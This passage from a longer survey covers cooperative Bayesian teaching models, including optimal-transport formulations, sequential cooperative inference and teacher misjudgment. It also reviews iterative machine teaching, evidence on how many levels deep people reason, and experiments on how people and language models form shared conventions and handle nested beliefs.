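where KL is relative entropy and ε and δ are weights of zero or more. The first term penalises disagreement between the plans. In the second, r × c is the plan in which data and hypotheses are independent, so this term measures how far the teacher's plan is from conveying nothing. The third penalises a teacher who uses the data with different frequencies from those the learner expects.

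The weight ε corresponds to 1/λ. Suppose the parties know only each other's priors, so their sets are as large as possible. If ε is above 1, the best choice for both is the plan that conveys nothing. If ε is 1, all plans that match both priors are equally good, as long as both parties use the same one. If ε is below 1, informative plans score better on the objective, but this can conflict with the need for both parties to use the same plan.

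The earlier transport model is the special case in which the learner's set contains a single plan, the teacher knows that plan, and the teacher's own plan must match both priors. When common ground is weak, by contrast, minimizing the objective doesn't determine which plan the parties choose. With two data, two hypotheses, uniform priors and ε below 1, the two opposite one-to-one codes tie for the lowest cost. If the parties solve the problem separately and choose different codes, the index is 0. Hao and colleagues treat how the parties establish common ground as a separate problem that comes before their own.

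Their formulation also connects teaching to variational autoencoders, machine-learning models in which an encoder compresses an input into a code and a decoder reconstructs the input from that code. Here the hypothesis is the input, the datum is the code, the teacher is the encoder and the learner is the decoder. Hao and colleagues prove that their objective equals the autoencoder's loss minus a constant, the entropy of the hypothesis prior. The main part of that loss is the learner's average surprisal at the true hypothesis. Neural networks can therefore represent the plans, even when the hypotheses form a continuum.

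In the first experiments, teacher and learner networks had between 5 and 80 hypotheses and an equal number of data points. At ε = 1, different random starting weights led to different final plans, as the theory predicts. The index was higher when the teacher's starting weights already favoured some data for each hypothesis than when they were nearly uniform. With 20 hypotheses, lowering ε below 1 tended to move the two plans further apart and reduce the index. As in the example with swapped rows, pushing for informative plans didn't help when there was too little to make the teacher and learner agree.

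In another set of experiments, the hypotheses were points from one, three or five bell-shaped clusters, and the teacher had 100 data to convey them. Hao and colleagues represented weaker common ground by drawing the starting weights from wider ranges. As the ranges widened, the learner's reconstructions became less accurate, the teacher used fewer of the data, and results varied more between runs. With the best values of ε and δ, the networks reconstructed the clusters well, and the teacher used the same datum for neighbouring points.

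The two networks trained together on a single loss, so each could adjust to the other throughout. The results therefore show which codes can develop under weak constraints, but not how well two parties would understand each other if they had formed their habits separately.

### Common ground between people and AI systems

People and language models have formed their habits separately, and several recent experiments test how well they communicate. If their tables differ, a person and a model could communicate badly even if two people, or two copies of the model, communicate well.

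*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern with tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. One partner described a figure and the other tried to pick it out of ten. After each turn, the partners learned whether the choice was right and swapped roles. They went through the whole set five times.

| Pair | Accuracy in the first block | Accuracy in the last block |
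|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |

People mostly used analogies, such as calling a figure an ice skater. Analogies made up 68 per cent of descriptions between two people but only 5 per cent between two copies of GPT-5, which relied much more on geometry. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told the model to use short analogies. Its exchanges with people became as brief as those between two people, but they were still less accurate and reused earlier words less. Two copies of the model did very well together when given the same instructions.

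A difference in style therefore can't explain the whole gap. Jones and colleagues suggest that people and models interpret the figures differently, which in the terms used here would be a difference in M. But a shared M can't fully explain success either, because two copies of GPT-5 presumably start with the same associations and were still right only 56 per cent of the time before they had some feedback.

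Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, found a different result for pairs of models. In their task, one partner described 12 baskets so that the other could put them in order, over four rounds with fixed roles. Among 89 pairs, accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points a round when both partners were people. It fell by about 5 points a round when both were copies of GPT-5.2, and by about 15 when the model described the baskets to a person.

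A follow-up paper, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), had pairs of identical models do the basket task with images from earlier rounds still available. Accuracy was high, so the lack of those images may have caused some of the earlier decline. Told only to be informative but concise, GPT-5.5 used about 710 words a round. Explicit instructions to shorten its descriptions cut this by 76 per cent, and accuracy in the last round was 97.5 per cent. The study didn't include people, and the paper warns that two copies of a model may accept each other's labels more easily than different partners would.

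Training on examples of people forming shared shorthand can also help models do it. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports large gains from this, though the models still fell short of people. The models learn to imitate the shorthand, but the training doesn't give them a speaker's reason for using it, which is to save effort.

The repair method assumes that somebody notices the difference. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) looked at whether this happens. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1 on puzzles in which a helper saw the target pattern and a worker chose four of 24 pieces to reproduce it. Pairs succeeded more often when the helper could see the worker's progress. Without that view, they asked for clarification less often and corrected each other less, though they might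 have been expected to check their understanding more. When one person asked whether a piece was right, the model replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next instruction.

Success didn't improve significantly over the four puzzles. People did start using the identification numbers the model had introduced for the pieces, while the model kept to its own detailed descriptions. Poelitz and colleagues think people were adapting to the model, possibly to make sure it understood them. In theory it is enough for one side to adjust, but here the person did most of the adjusting.

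These experiments use models no newer than GPT-5.5 and measure accuracy, length and shared wording, not M itself. A more direct test would be to ask people and models separately how well each description fits each figure, compare the cross ratios, and check whether mixed pairs fail most often on the figures where the ratios differ.

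## What changes when examples arrive one at a time?

In the models so far, the teacher sends a single datum and the learner draws a conclusion from it. Most teaching takes several examples, and a teacher can choose each one based on how the learner interpreted the earlier ones. Junqi Wang, Pei Wang and Patrick Shafto extended the model to this case in 2020, calling it sequential cooperative Bayesian inference. The learner still reaches the truth, but only if the teacher has a good estimate of the learner's beliefs.

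### The procedure

The teacher and learner share a matrix M with only positive entries, a starting belief in each hypothesis, and the assumption that all n data are equally common. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Both parties scale M until every row sums to 1/n and every column sums to the learner's current belief in that hypothesis.
2. The teacher divides the true hypothesis's column by its sum and draws a datum with the resulting probabilities.
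3. The learner divides that datum's row by its sum, which gives his new belief.
4. The new belief sets the column sums for the next round.

The teacher doesn't need to ask what the learner now thinks, because she can do his arithmetic herself.

Take an M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and suppose that both hypotheses start out equally likely and h1 is true. The first plan has rows (1/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/3), so the teacher sends d1 with probability 2/3. Suppose she does. The learner's belief in h1 rises to 2/3, and the columns must now sum to 2/3 and 1/3. The second plan is

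| | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.406 | 0.094 |
| d2 | 0.260 | 0.240 |

The teacher now sends d1 with probability 0.406 / 0.667 = 0.61. The learner's belief in h1 rises to 0.81 if she sends d1 and falls to 0.52 if she sends d2.

An ordinary Bayesian learner, who gets examples drawn at random with the probabilities in M's normalised columns, would reach a belief in h1 of 0.80 or 0.50, regardless of the order of the examples. Order does matter for the cooperative learner, whose belief is 0.52 after d1 then d2, but 0.48 after d2 then d1. Averaged over everything the teacher might send, the cooperative learner's belief in h1 after two examples is 0.598, compared with 0.600 for the Bayesian, so with this M cooperation gains nothing in the first two rounds.

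### Why the learner ends up certain of the truth

A learning procedure is consistent if the learner becomes certain of the true hypothesis as examples accumulate. The sequential model is consistent if every entry of M is positive and no column is a multiple of another.

To see why, consider the learner's odds on a rival h′ against the true hypothesis h. If P is the current plan, the odds after datum d_i are P_ih′ / P_ih. The teacher sends d_i with probability P_ih / P(h), where P(h) is the learner's current belief in h. The average of the new odds is therefore

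Σ (P_ih / P(h)) × (P_ih′ / P_ih) = P(h′) / P(h),

which is what the odds were before. Probability theorists call such a quantity a martingale, and one that can't go below zero must settle down. The odds could settle at a positive value only if further data left them unchanged, which would require the two columns of M to be proportional. So they go to zero. Their average stays constant only because a few increasingly rare runs have very high odds on the rival.

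The same fact limits how often the learner becomes confident in a wrong hypothesis. The chance that the odds of a wrong hypothesis against the true one ever rise to K times their starting value is at most 1/K. With two hypotheses and even starting odds, the learner becomes 95 per cent sure of the wrong one in at most one run in 19. Ordinary Bayesian inference has these properties too, so the case for cooperative inference depends on whether it learns faster.

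### How fast he gets there

For an ordinary Bayesian learner, each example reduces the log-odds of a rival hypothesis, on average, by the relative entropy between the true hypothesis's data distribution and the rival's. The rival with the smallest relative entropy is ruled out most slowly, so it determines how fast the learner converges on the truth.

The cooperative rate has a different formula. Once the learner is nearly certain of h, almost all of the plan lies in that column. Every row must still sum to 1/n, so the teacher uses all the data about equally often. Scaling has then divided each row by roughly M_ih, which makes the rival's column proportional to the ratios r_i = M_ih′ / M_ih. The average fall in log-odds per example is

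rate = log(average of r_i) − average of log r_i,

again taking the smallest value among the rivals. This is the relative entropy between a uniform distribution and the rival's rescaled column.

Either the cooperative or the Bayesian learner can be faster. For the M in the example, the ratios are 1/2 and 2, so the cooperative rate is log 1.25 = 0.223, slightly below the Bayesian rate of 0.231. If M instead has rows (0.9, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.2), and h1 is true, the cooperative rate is 0.080 and the Bayesian rate is 0.037. Starting from even odds, the learner then needs about 58 examples to reach typical odds of 100 to 1 with a cooperative teacher and about 126 without one. A random source sends d1 nine times out of ten, even though d1 hardly distinguishes the hypotheses, while the cooperative teacher ends up sending d2 half the time.

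Averaging over many tables favours cooperation. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and we draw each one's data distribution uniformly at random. The average Bayesian rate is 1 − 1/n, which is always below 1. The average cooperative rate rises with n:

| Number of data | Average Bayesian rate | Average cooperative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.01 |

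Since the cooperative average passes 1 at five data and never falls, it is higher for every table size with two hypotheses. With three or more hypotheses, the same reasoning proves an advantage only when there are enough data, and the evidence for smaller tables is numerical.

### Assuming a teacher who isn't there

A cooperative learner can go wrong when nobody is teaching him. In *Generalized Belief Transport*, Wang and colleagues consider a learner who knows how often each datum occurs and receives data at exactly those frequencies from a source that does not respond to him. A Bayesian learner becomes certain of whichever hypothesis fits the source best. The cooperative learner also becomes certain of one hypothesis, but his chance of settling on any given hypothesis equals his prior probability for it. If he starts at 50:50 between two hypotheses, he is as likely to settle on the one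 that fits worse as on the one that fits better.

This happens because the plan's columns sum to the learner's current beliefs. When he learns from such a source, his belief after the next datum equals his current belief on average, and he continues learning until he is certain.

Wang and colleagues take a more favourable view. The column for the winning hypothesis comes to match the source's true frequencies, so the learner gains an accurate description of the source even if none of his original hypotheses described it. That description is useful for predicting the data, but much less useful for finding out which hypothesis is true.

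Their simulations varied the penalty for departing from the known data frequencies, with 400,000 sequences for each of nine learners. As the penalty rose, the outcome changed gradually from Bayesian to cooperative. When the source changed in a regular cycle, the beliefs of Bayesian and sequential cooperative learners tended to settle, while those of learners with moderate penalties on both marginals kept following the cycle.

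### A teacher who misjudges the learner

A teacher who misjudges the learner's initial beliefs can leave him certain of something false. Suppose they share M, but the learner gives the true hypothesis a starting probability of 0.5 and the teacher thinks he gives it 0.6. As examples arrive, she tracks beliefs that he doesn't hold.

With two hypotheses, if the learner's starting belief in the truth, b_L, is lower than the b_T the teacher assumes, the learner ends up certain of the wrong hypothesis with probability exactly 1 − b_L / b_T. The formula comes from comparing the teacher with a source that sends all data equally often. Under that source, by the result on fair gambles, the real learner becomes certain of the truth with probability b_L, and the learner the teacher imagines does so with probability b_T. The real learner's belief stays below the imagined learner's after every datum, so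 any sequence that convinces the real learner of the truth also convinces the imagined one. The teacher produces only sequences that convince the imagined learner. A share b_L / b_T of them also convince the real learner, and the rest leave him certain of the wrong hypothesis.

| Learner's true starting belief | Teacher's estimate of it | Chance he ends certain of the wrong hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
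| 0.5 | 0.5 or less | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 38% |

A teacher who overestimates the learner stops correcting him too early, while underestimating him does no lasting harm. Once she believes he has understood, she sends each example about equally often. If he is nearly certain of the wrong hypothesis by then, he expects the same even mixture from a teacher of that hypothesis, so the examples confirm his mistake. By contrast, an ordinary Bayesian learner with random data recovers from any prior that doesn't rule out the truth.

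The model is stable in the sense that a small mistake about the prior, or a small difference between the parties' versions of M, creates only a small chance of failure. After enough rounds, the real and the imaginary learner are both nearly certain of a hypothesis, and they seldom change their minds after that. If the two versions of M are nearly equal, both learners almost always reach the same hypothesis.

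Large differences between teacher and learner do much more harm here than in the one-shot game. The pair whose tables had swapped rows got an index of 0.495 from a single datum, barely below chance. Over many rounds, starting from even beliefs, the learner's belief in the truth is always one minus what the teacher thinks it is, so the learner becomes certain of the wrong hypothesis every time.

### Planning one example or the whole sequence

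The sequential teacher plans only her next example, which can be short-sighted. Suppose the true hypothesis has six rivals, numbered 1 to 6, and a simple learner discards whatever an example rules out. Example A rules out 1, 2, 3 and 4, example B rules out 1, 2 and 5, and example C rules out 3, 4 and 6. A teacher who picks the best next example starts with A, and one rival survives whether she follows it with B or C. If she plans both examples together, she sends B and C, which rule out all six rivals.

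*Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis* (2021) puts the two approaches into one formula, in which the teacher chooses the next v examples together to bring the learner as close as possible to the target after v steps. One-at-a-time teaching is the case v = 1. The amount of computation grows quickly with v, since there are 3.2 million ways to choose five examples in order from 20 data points when repeats are allowed.

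Yang and colleagues also apply the cooperative equations to a whole sequence at once, by letting the datum stand for an entire data set, so that each sequence becomes one row of a larger M. This can do worse than the round-by-round procedure. For the M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), treating the four possible pairs of examples as equally common gives an average belief in the truth of 0.59, compared with 0.598 round by round. With the larger table, the teacher has to use every pair equally often, including pairs that give the learner no information.

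### Learners trained by gradient descent

Scaling a table is impossible when the hypotheses are the possible settings of a neural network. Such a learner keeps a single current setting of its parameters, ν, and after each example takes a small step that reduces its error:

new ν = ν − η g,

where g is the gradient of the error on that example and η is the learning rate. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) introduced teachers for learners of this kind. If the target is ν*, expanding the squared distance to it shows that one step reduces that distance by

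2η (ν − ν*) · g − η² |g|².

The best next example maximizes this quantity. When the error function is convex, the teacher can replace the first term with 2η times the difference between the learner's error on the example and the target's error on it. She can compute this difference from his predictions, without seeing his parameters.

In that scheme the learner treats the examples as if they were random. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, built one that also considers why the teacher chose them. In each round, the teacher picks one of about 20 random candidates. The learner models her as choosing with probability proportional to the exponential of β times each candidate's estimated benefit, and adjusts its parameters to make her actual choice more probable:

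new ν = ν − η g − 2βη² (g − average g),

where the average is over the candidates, weighted by how likely she was to choose each. The last term contains what the learner infers from the examples she passed over. The recursion stops there, since the teacher still assumes a learner who ignores her intentions.

Suppose a learner has to find the slope of a line through the origin. The true slope is 2, and the learner starts at 0 and uses half the squared error with a learning rate of η = 0.1. The teacher can show the point at x = 1 or the one at x = 1/2, and picks x = 1. An ordinary learner moves to 0.2. With β = 20, a teacher-aware learner moves to about 0.42, because the teacher is more likely to pick x = 1 when the true slope is further from 0.

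Yuan and colleagues prove that, with a large enough β, the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress per step as the ordinary one if the chosen example points it closer to the target than the runner-up would. Under further conditions, the teacher-aware learner also converges at least as fast overall, though it isn't guaranteed to be faster. One of these conditions is that a learner who starts closer to the target than another remains at least as close after the best example.

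In experiments on regression, image classification and learning rewards from demonstrations, the teacher-aware learner was much faster than the ordinary one. It converged within 2,000 steps on tasks where the ordinary learner had made only limited progress, and knowing just one of the rejected candidates was enough to help. Part of this advantage may come from bigger steps, though. Every learner used a learning rate of 0.001, but Yuan and colleagues tuned β separately, to around 10,000. At that value the extra term has 20 times the weight of the ordinary one, so a fairer test would also tune the ordinary learner's rate.

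They also had people teach the colours of a five-by-five map by choosing the most helpful of ten arrows. The teacher-aware learner improved more than the ordinary one on all five maps, though less than it did with a machine teacher. When the teacher chose at random, it gained nothing from its assumption about the teacher, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that it was inferring too much from the choices. A simple model of the teacher can therefore work with human teachers, but only if they are trying to help.

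### Keeping track of the learner

More recent work focuses on what the teacher believes about the learner. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studies a robot that learns what people want from pairs of examples, one better than the other. If the robot picks the pairs itself, each answer gives it at most one bit of information on average, because it can't know in advance which half of its hypotheses the answer will remove. A teacher who knows the answer can choose a pair that removes three quarters of them, which gives it two bits. In simulations, a teacher who knew exactly what the robot believed needed about half as many rounds.

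That advantage shrank when four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, since each went on teaching things the robot already knew. Mirenzi and Admoni let the robot reply with a pair of its own, chosen to correct the current teacher's biggest misunderstanding of its beliefs. This recovered more of the lost advantage than a plain summary of the robot's beliefs did. In a study with 101 people, it also left the robot closer to the true goal than a summary or no reply did. In the rounds that participants taught themselves, however, it did better than no reply but no better than a summary. This may be because the method assumes that people absorb each reply exactly as the robot would. The robot takes each pair literally and doesn't reason about why the teacher chose it, so a teacher's mistakes slow its learning without making it certain of something false.

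Teachers of groups face the same difficulty. In the simulations in *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (2025), a teacher who tracked her students' beliefs but took no questions raised the share of students who identified the concept from 81 to 91 per cent. But every student finished in only 40 of 300 episodes, down from 102, because she could stop before the slowest student had enough information. In some teacher-led control conditions, every student finished in all 300 episodes, so letting students ask questions isn't the only remedy.

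Language models also teach better when they model their students. *Teaching the Harness* (2026) compares a teacher model that first builds a profile of its student to a teacher model without one. The profile improved results across four main runs, with the largest gains on tasks with tight execution constraints, and the saved lessons continued to help the student after the teacher was removed.

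## How many levels deep do people reason?

In the two-toy example, a teacher and learner who reason to level 1 reach an index of 4/5, but need 49 levels to reach 0.99. How well the fixed point describes people therefore depends on how many levels deep they reason. Much of the evidence on this comes from behavioural game theory, where players usually compete rather than cooperate.

### Counting steps in a guessing game

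In one such game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Nobody should go above 67, since the average can't exceed 100. If nobody goes above 67, nobody should go above 45, and so on down to zero, the only equilibrium. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that the average in experiments is typically between 20 and 35.

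A level-k model explains this by starting from a level-0 player who picks at random, averaging 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and picks 22. The level-0 player is less informed than the literal teacher in cooperative inference, who follows M.

In the cognitive-hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues, players have a more varied picture of one another. Someone who thinks k steps ahead expects the others to take anywhere from 0 to k − 1 steps, in the proportions in which such players really occur. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

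f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. Each share is τ/k times the one before, so deep thinkers quickly become rare. Camerer and colleagues justify this by the limits of working memory. With τ = 1.5, the two models give these guesses:

| Steps | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive-hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | random, averaging 50 | random, averaging 50 |
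| 1 | 33% | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 13% | 15 | 24 |
| 4 or more | 7% | under 10 | 22–23 |

The last column levels off at about 22, because even a player with unlimited depth expects the others to average about 33. So a guess well above zero doesn't prove that the player couldn't reason further. In *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) think, on evidence they consider inconclusive, that people stop early mainly because they don't expect others to go further.

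### From choices to depth

For each of 24 sets of data from this guessing game, Camerer and colleagues found the τ that brought the predicted average closest to the actual one. The estimates ranged from 0 to 4.9, with a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. The estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimate in one version of the game. Across 60 estimates from other games, the median was 1.55, and half were between 0.98 and 2.21.

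Modellers of communication sometimes borrow these figures. Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, caps recursion at depth 2 in a model of how readers judge false claims, partly because of the 2004 results. But Camerer and colleagues mention that τ was below 1 in unpublished data from signalling games, where a player has to work out what another player's signal reveals. Signalling games are closer to teaching than number-guessing is, so the usual figure of 1.5 may be too high for teaching.

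An average can also hide differences in how deeply people reason. The mixed population in the table averages 33.5, almost exactly what it would average if everyone took one step. The spread of guesses is more informative. When more than 7,500 newspaper readers played, their guesses peaked near the level-1, level-2 and level-3 numbers, which would not happen if everyone reasoned to the same depth.

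Even when guesses peak at a number, we can't infer from the peak alone how people reached it. Someone might rule out every number above 67, take the middle of what remains, and guess two-thirds of that. They would also arrive at 22, the level-2 guess, without thinking about a level-1 player.

To separate such rules, Costa-Gomes and Crawford had 88 people play 16 different two-person games without feedback. Each player had a permitted range and a target, and earned more the closer their guess was to their target times their partner's guess. Suppose your range is 300 to 500 with a target of 0.7, and your partner's is 100 to 900 with a target of 1.5. At level 1, you expect your partner to guess at random, averaging 500, so you choose 0.7 × 500 = 350. At level 2, you expect a level-1 partner, who chooses 1.5 × 400 = 600, so you choose 0.7 × 600 = 420. Level 3 gives 367.5 and equilibrium gives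 500. Over the 16 games, each rule produces a different series of guesses.

Of the 88 players, 43 matched one rule to within half a point in at least seven games. Twenty of these were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, while eight played the equilibrium. The results favoured level-k reasoning over the elimination of bad numbers. This is unusually strong evidence that some people reason in a short chain of steps, because a player is very unlikely to match a rule this closely in so many games by chance. But only about half of the players did so, and after further tests Costa-Gomes and Crawford left 33 of the 88 unclassified.

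A person's depth of reasoning in one game does not reliably predict their depth in another. In a study that Crawford and colleagues describe, players' estimated levels were only weakly correlated between a number-guessing game and hide-and-seek. A person's estimated level can also depend on whether it is inferred from their expectations or their choices. In another study, people's stated expectations of their partners were mostly close to a level-2 player's, but their choices were mostly close to a level-1 player's.

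### Near-equilibrium without equilibrium reasoning

A group can also end up close to a fixed point that none of its members has worked out. In a market-entry game, each player decides whether to enter a market with room for a limited number of entrants. Entrants earn 1 if they all fit and nothing if they don't, and anyone who stays out earns 0.5. Players can't communicate, yet even on the first try about as many enter as the market can hold, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote "looks like magic" to a psychologist.

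Camerer and colleagues explain how people decide whether to enter a market with limited room by assuming that players reason to different depths. Players who take no steps of reasoning enter half the time. Those who take one step enter only if the market has room for more than half of the players, and those who take more steps fill the gaps they expect the others to leave, which brings total entry close to the equilibrium. Too many players still enter small markets and too few enter large ones, because those who take no steps enter half the time whatever the market's size.

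### Teaching and showing

Choices in cooperative tasks usually reveal less about how many levels deep people reason than choices in the guessing game do. Each additional level leads to a different guess in that game, but in most teaching tasks it only strengthens a preference that the first level already created.

The rectangle game does not show whether people reason beyond level 1. Shafto and colleagues found that their fixed-point model clearly beat random sampling, but a level-1 teacher would also put her two points in opposite corners. A literal learner who sees two points inside the rectangle considers every rectangle that contains both, and points in opposite corners leave the fewest possibilities. The experiment does show that people need no practice in the game to expect opposite corners, since 26 of the students who expected them had not taught first.

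People also teach through their actions. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues had 59 people move through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves without knowing the goal. Players could reach one of the goals by going up and then right, or right and then up. Going right first also fit a different goal, so going up first was clearer. People had three trials with each goal where the route mattered. Those who were showing took the clearer route in 1.82 of the three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing the task.

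In a second experiment, with 58 people, each of three tile colours was either safe to step on or carried a penalty. People only doing the task took efficient routes. Those demonstrating it walked across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and looped back and forth at the borders between safe colours. A standard learning algorithm inferred the values of the tiles better from the demonstrations than from the efficient routes, even though it treated the demonstrations as ordinary behaviour.

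Ho and colleagues used a one-step model. The demonstrator assumes the observer thinks she is just doing the task, and she chooses the path that would best lead the observer to the truth. This makes her a level-1 teacher. The model fit the showing group better than a model of ordinary planning did, even when the planner could behave more randomly. The planning model included no teaching, so the result supports at least one level but does not show whether people use more. People who were showing also swerved more on the way to one goal, which the one-step model did not predict.

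### Depth and sharpness in reference games

Reference games come closer to measuring depth. In 2014, Adam Vogel and colleagues reported an online experiment with the same pattern of words and objects as the three faces described earlier (hat and glasses, glasses and moustache, moustache only). Participants saw a one-word message and chose the face they thought the speaker meant.

Zaslavsky and colleagues fitted the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model to these choices, with equal priors and no costs. They started from a literal learner, so at depth 1 the learner interprets a speaker who is addressing a literal learner. The fit improved over the first few rounds and then got worse. RSA did best at depth 1 with α = 0.9, where its predictions correlated at 0.98 with people's choices. The rate–distortion variant did best at depth 5 with α = 1.2, where the correlation was 0.97.

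The same choices therefore look one level deep in one model and five levels deep in the other. At α = 1 the variant stops changing almost immediately, so at α = 1.2 each round changes it only slightly. The five rounds are updates in an equation, and the data give no evidence that participants went through five stages of thought.

These correlations are also less impressive than they look. The meanings of the words already fix five of the nine probabilities in the learner's table at 0 or 1. Over the whole table, a literal learner's predictions have a correlation of 0.97 with those of the best RSA learner. The four probabilities that depend on reasoning come in two pairs that each sum to 1, so two numbers describe them:

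| Learner | "Glasses" means the face with glasses and a moustache | "Moustache" means the face with only a moustache |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Depth 1, α = 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Depth 2, α = 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Depth 1, α = 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited depth, α = 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Depth of reasoning and sharpness of choice (α) are hard to tell apart. For example, a speaker might say "glasses" when two faces have glasses and one of them also has a hat. A speaker who meant the face with the hat would probably have said "hat", so the learner leans towards the other face. He leans further if he reasons one level deeper or if the speaker chooses more sharply. If two-thirds of participants pick that face, depth 2 with α = 0.9 and depth 1 with α = 1.6 both explain the result.

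The word "moustache" can separate the effect of depth from that of α. To a literal learner, "glasses" and "moustache" are equally good names for the face that has both, so a speaker describing that face to him uses each word half the time, whatever α is. A depth-1 learner who hears "moustache" therefore gives the face with only a moustache a probability of 2/3 at every α, and a higher probability requires another round of reasoning. This test works only if participants choose each face in proportion to the probability they give it. If they always pick the likelier face, they will appear to reason more deeply than they do.

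Zaslavsky and colleagues argue that α sets the balance between ease and success, while depth is only how far the parties have moved towards that balance. They therefore reject the common view that depth and α trade off against each other. The distinction is sound, but it matters most over many rounds. Human choices seem to reflect only one or two rounds, when the paths for different values of α are still close together.

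Differences between people complicate this further. If 59 per cent of participants choose the second face after "glasses", every participant might have reasoned one level deep and been 59 per cent sure of that face. Alternatively, 82 per cent might have taken the word literally and guessed, while the other 18 per cent always chose the second face. Michael Franke and Judith Degen compared these two kinds of explanation for their own reference games in 2016, and found that a model with a mixture of depths predicted people's choices better than one with a single depth, especially for listeners. A depth fitted to pooled answers may therefore not describe any individual's reasoning.

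### Short chains or learned habits

The case for truncated models is strongest when a task is new. In the 16 guessing games, people's first responses fell into distinct classes at levels 1 to 3, and records of which payoffs they looked up generally agreed with those levels. Transcripts of pairs discussing what to guess as a team give more direct evidence. More than half of these players started from some idea of what a naive player would do, and most followed rules that built on it one response at a time, going through intermediate stages that a fixed-point model does not include.

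But the number of levels changes with the game, the players, the stakes and the model's equations, so a modeller who measures a depth of 1.5 in one task can't safely assume the same depth in another.

Fixed points describe people's behavior better after practice. When the same group plays the guessing game repeatedly, its average guess moves close to zero. This can happen without anyone reasoning more deeply. If everyone guesses two-thirds of the previous round's average, a group that starts at 30 falls below 1 after nine more rounds. Crawford and colleagues point out that, in general, learning can converge to an outcome that an analyst needs fixed-point reasoning to describe, even though the players never reason that way.

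People get a lot of this practice from everyday teaching and conversation. They have heard "some" and "all" thousands of times and have seen many teachers choose examples. This fits Shafto and colleagues' finding that students learned in a way closer to the model's predictions after they had taken a turn at teaching.

The habit account is weak because it can explain almost any stable behaviour afterwards. To test it, an experimenter could give people an unfamiliar M without feedback, then many rounds with feedback, and then a second unfamiliar M. If people reason through a short chain on new problems and reach the fixed point by habit on familiar ones, their first answers should cluster at low levels, their practised answers should approach the fixed point, and their answers to the second M should return to low levels. Until someone runs such a test, this combined account fits the evidence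 best.

### Language models and nested beliefs

Researchers usually test how deeply language models reason about others by asking about nested beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the number of names in such a question overstates its difficulty. If all four watched together as someone last moved the cake, the answer is the place it was moved to, and a model can get it right without telling the four perspectives apart.

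A stricter proposed count is the number of different events that settle a chain of beliefs, starting with Amy's own belief, then what she thinks Ben believes, and so on. Only the latest event that settles each belief is counted. Of the 120 fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, an existing test, only three needed four different events, and the average was about two. For 85 per cent of the 120 questions, the correct answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location.

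You and colleagues then wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer of belief depends on a different event. They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all the questions, and 20 people on a small sample of them.

| Layers of belief | Four models, without extended thinking | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| 3 | 43.6% | 58.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 6.7% |
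| 5 | 21.9% | 11.7% |

With extended thinking, the models got 60.5 per cent right at four layers and 57.9 per cent at five. The people couldn't reread the stories, so their scores partly measure memory and can't be compared fairly with the models'.

Many of the errors came from stopping too early. When two smaller models got a four-layer question wrong, 75 per cent of Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers and 50 per cent of Qwen3-32B's were correct for a shorter chain of the same names. In another test by You and colleagues, the models only recorded who had seen what, and an ordinary program looked up the answer. With extended thinking, this raised accuracy to 83.2 per cent at four layers and 85.8 per cent at five. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the right event, which a program can do.

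Scores also depend on the format. When You and colleagues also set 900 questions as multiple choice with seven options, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 34.0 to 92.4 per cent, while GPT-6 Sol's rose only from 55.4 to 58.3 per cent. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) report in *ToM4AI 2026* that, at a 2026 workshop, the psychologist Geoff Bird called on researchers to abandon inadequate tests of this kind of reasoning.

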